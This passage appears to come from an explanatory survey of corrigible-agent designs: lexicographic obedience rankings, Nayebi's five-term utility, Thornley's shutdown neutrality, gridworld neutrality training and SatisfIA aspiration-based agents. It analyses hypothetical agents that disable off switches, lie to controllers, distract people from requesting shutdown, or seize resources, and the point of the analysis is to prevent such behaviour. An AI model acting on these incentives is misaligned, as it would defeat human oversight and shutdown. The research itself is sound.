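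They think obedience to a shutdown instruction is easier to rank first because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences. For example, an aircraft's autopilot can shut down safely if a qualified pilot is present. Such preparation deals with the danger of obeying, but not with the uncertainty about whether the agent will manage to obey. If checking the wiring of its switch makes obedience slightly more likely, an agent that ranks obedience first should keep checking the wiring and never start its tasks. The top criterion could avoid this problem by depending only on whether the agent tries to disobey, which it can control.

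An agent that puts obedience first can also have a reason to influence which instruction it receives. Suppose shutting down on request has utility (1, 5), and continuing to work because nobody made the request has utility (1, 20). The agent obeys in both cases, so the second level decides, and the agent would rather distract a person who is about to ask it to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues require only that the agent comply with the instruction it is given. In their model, the instruction is fixed before the agent acts, so the model doesn't cover this kind of interference, although Thornley's second condition does.

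They suggest a similar order for instructions to language models. A system prompt, text that an operator gives the model in addition to the user's messages, would have strict priority over what the user asks. This could work well if the system prompt consists of definite rules, because answers that satisfy all the rules tie, and the user's request decides between them. If the system prompt instead asks the model to be as harmless as possible, hardly any two answers will tie, so the user's request will rarely matter.

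### Five ranked terms

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks more than obedience. ("Corrigible" describes an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off.) In Nayebi's basic game, the agent can act immediately and disable the off switch, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Its utility has five terms, in descending order of priority:

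1. Deference, which is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts immediately or switches itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which is 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Avoiding actions that change what it could achieve later.
5. The ordinary task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The second and third terms discourage the agent from damaging the switch or lying to the person who controls it, both of which a simple rule of obedience could allow.

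Nayebi calls the order lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum. With weights α₁ to α₅, each larger than the next, the conditions are

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|,

where c is a negative number no lower than −1. The last condition resembles Kohli and Jedidi's, with |c| as the smallest step and 2B as the full range of the task reward. If B is 1 and c is −0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient.

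These weights don't rank every list of five values lexicographically. Acting without approval loses 2 × 34 = 68 on the first term, while the other terms could gain as much as 23 + 44 + 21 + 2 = 90. Nayebi's theorem applies to the options in this game, where the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

The deference term avoids the problem of tiny probabilities because it depends on the agent's own action. Its value is always exactly 1 when the agent waits, so plans that involve waiting tie on this first term, and the agent can use the remaining terms to choose between them. The drawback is that someone has to approve everything the agent does.

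Nayebi also bounds how often the agent can fail if it learns the five terms or plans imperfectly. In the basic game, the chance of failure is at most a constant times a measure of the combined error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to 11%. Larger gaps between the weights would lower the constant but could also magnify errors in the higher terms.

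The guarantee for many rounds of decisions is much narrower than it seems. It requires three safety margins each to exceed

2Sγ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. One of these margins is always smaller than α₄, while S is more than four times α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, which means that γ must be less than 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps for agents that care more about the future, but this can't satisfy the condition as stated, because larger weights also make S larger.

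### Leaving shutdown unranked

Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent no preference about when it shuts down. The agent can prefer one outcome to another only if it shuts down at the same time in both. If it makes paperclips, for example, it prefers making ten in an hour to five in an hour, but has no preference between five in an hour and a thousand in a day. Its preferences are incomplete, so improving one of two outcomes with different shutdown times doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent then has no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown.

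Giving obedience strict priority requires designers to define it well enough to rule out every form of interference, including manipulation. Thornley's proposal only requires them to make the agent neutral about how long it runs, even if its other goals are bad. But the agent then has no reason to help keep the switch working, whereas an agent with Nayebi's second term does.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about how long a game lasts. The games take place in gridworlds, simple grids where an agent moves one square at a time, collects coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths, and usefulness by how many coins it collects compared with the most it could collect in a game of the length it chose. The agents scored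 close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly and still perform badly. Suppose a short game offers at most one coin and a long one at most 100. A neutral agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every available coin gets the maximum score for usefulness. But it averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always extended the game could get 100. This gap grows without limit as more coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The objection matters most when running longer is a legitimate part of the task. It matters less when the agent would have to disable a shutdown button to get the extra time, because the designers want it to give up those coins.

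### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Another approach is to give the agent a goal that it can fulfil without maximising anything. SatisfIA, a research project on such designs, calls these goals aspirations. In the simplest case, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. A satisficing agent that needs at least five apples, by contrast, may still collect as many as it can.

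In one of the project's examples, an agent starts at home and wants apples from a market. It can walk, which always gets it there, or take public transport, which has a one-third chance of arriving too late. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected number for each action:

- Staying at home gives 0.
- Public transport gives from 2 to 4.
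- Walking gives from 3 to 6.

The agent can therefore achieve any expected number of apples from zero to six. If its aspiration is five, it can walk to the market and buy six apples with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3. In general, it chooses one action that would fall short of the aspiration and one that would exceed it, randomises between them so that the expected result equals the aspiration, and then sets a new aspiration for whatever state it reaches. SatisfIA proves that this method meets any achievable aspiration exactly if the agent predicts the probabilities correctly.

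An aspiration alone doesn't prevent extreme actions. An agent could meet it on average by randomising between the policy that maximises the target quantity and the one that minimises it. An agent tasked with restoring the Earth's average temperature to a pre-industrial level might randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

A satiable goal has the advantage that many policies usually meet its target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as low impact on the world. SatisfIA suggests discarding actions that do badly on one safety measure, then applying a second measure to the rest, much as Manzini and Mariotti's shopper eliminates options.

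Good measures are hard to find. Suppose the agent's goal is to pick 14 apples in a week, and it can pick up to six a day. One simple measure penalises aspirations near the limits of what is achievable, which leads the agent to pick six apples on each of the first two days. Another penalises large daily amounts, which leads the agent to pick nothing for four days, two apples on the fifth, and six on each of the last two. Neither measure spreads the work out, because each evaluates only one step ahead.

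SatisfIA also requires a fixed decision procedure, separate from the agent's model of the world. This excludes an agent that consists of a single trained neural network, so the guarantees don't apply to a language model merely instructed to aim for five apples.

### Does having enough make an agent stop?

A homeostatic goal is to keep something near a set level, as a thermostat does with temperature. Too much is as bad as too little, so an agent with such a goal has no reason to accumulate more and more of the quantity. But it may accumulate other things that help it keep the quantity near that level.

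The same problem affects any agent that maximises the chance of having enough. Suppose an agent needs four units of medicine and is 90% sure that it has them. Each time it checks its stock and corrects any mistake, its remaining doubt falls by 90%, so it is 99% sure after one check and 99.9% sure after two. Having five units is no better for it than having four, but another check always raises its expected utility. It might also guard the medicine or buy spare units, and it could always use more resources to do so.

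How long it continues depends on how it makes decisions.

| Rule | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Maximise the chance of having enough | no limit |
| The same, with saving effort as a lower want | no limit |
| Maximise that chance minus 0.001 for each check | 2 |
| Ignore any chance above 99.9%, then save effort | 2 |
| Make the chance exactly 95% | 0 or 1, at random |

The objection therefore applies to an agent that maximises the probability of reaching a satiable goal, but not to every agent with such a goal. Adding a lower-ranked goal of saving effort doesn't help, because it would matter only if two options gave the same probability of having enough, and they never do. A penalty on the same scale as the main goal does make the agent stop, but only if the designers include every penalty that matters. If the checks disturb other people and the formula leaves this out, the agent will ignore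 the disturbance.

A cap on the probability of success works even if the designers overlook some harms, at least after the agent reaches the cap. An agent that can't reach 99.9% keeps trying. Its choices can also violate the independence axiom, like those of the investor who tolerates a 1% chance of ruin.

The agent with a 95% aspiration has no incentive to seek certainty, but it must deliberately forgo some of its chance of success. It makes a check with probability 5/9, which brings its average chance of success to 95%. SatisfIA's designs also allow a range of values, such as 95% to 100%, and the agent may use other criteria to choose any point in the range. This removes the pressure towards certainty but still allows the agent to seek it. The project acknowledges that an agent which doesn't maximise might cause other agents to maximise, and leaves that problem for later work.

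Bounded utility offers weaker protection. An agent whose utility for x units of resources is 1 − e^(−x) always wants more, but it won't give up three secure units, worth 0.95, for a 90% chance of seizing any larger amount. In principle, people could offer such an agent a modest, secure share of resources in return for cooperation. But the offer has to be credible. If the agent thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving its three units, the offer is worth 0.475, and a 90% chance of seizing ten units is worth almost twice as much.
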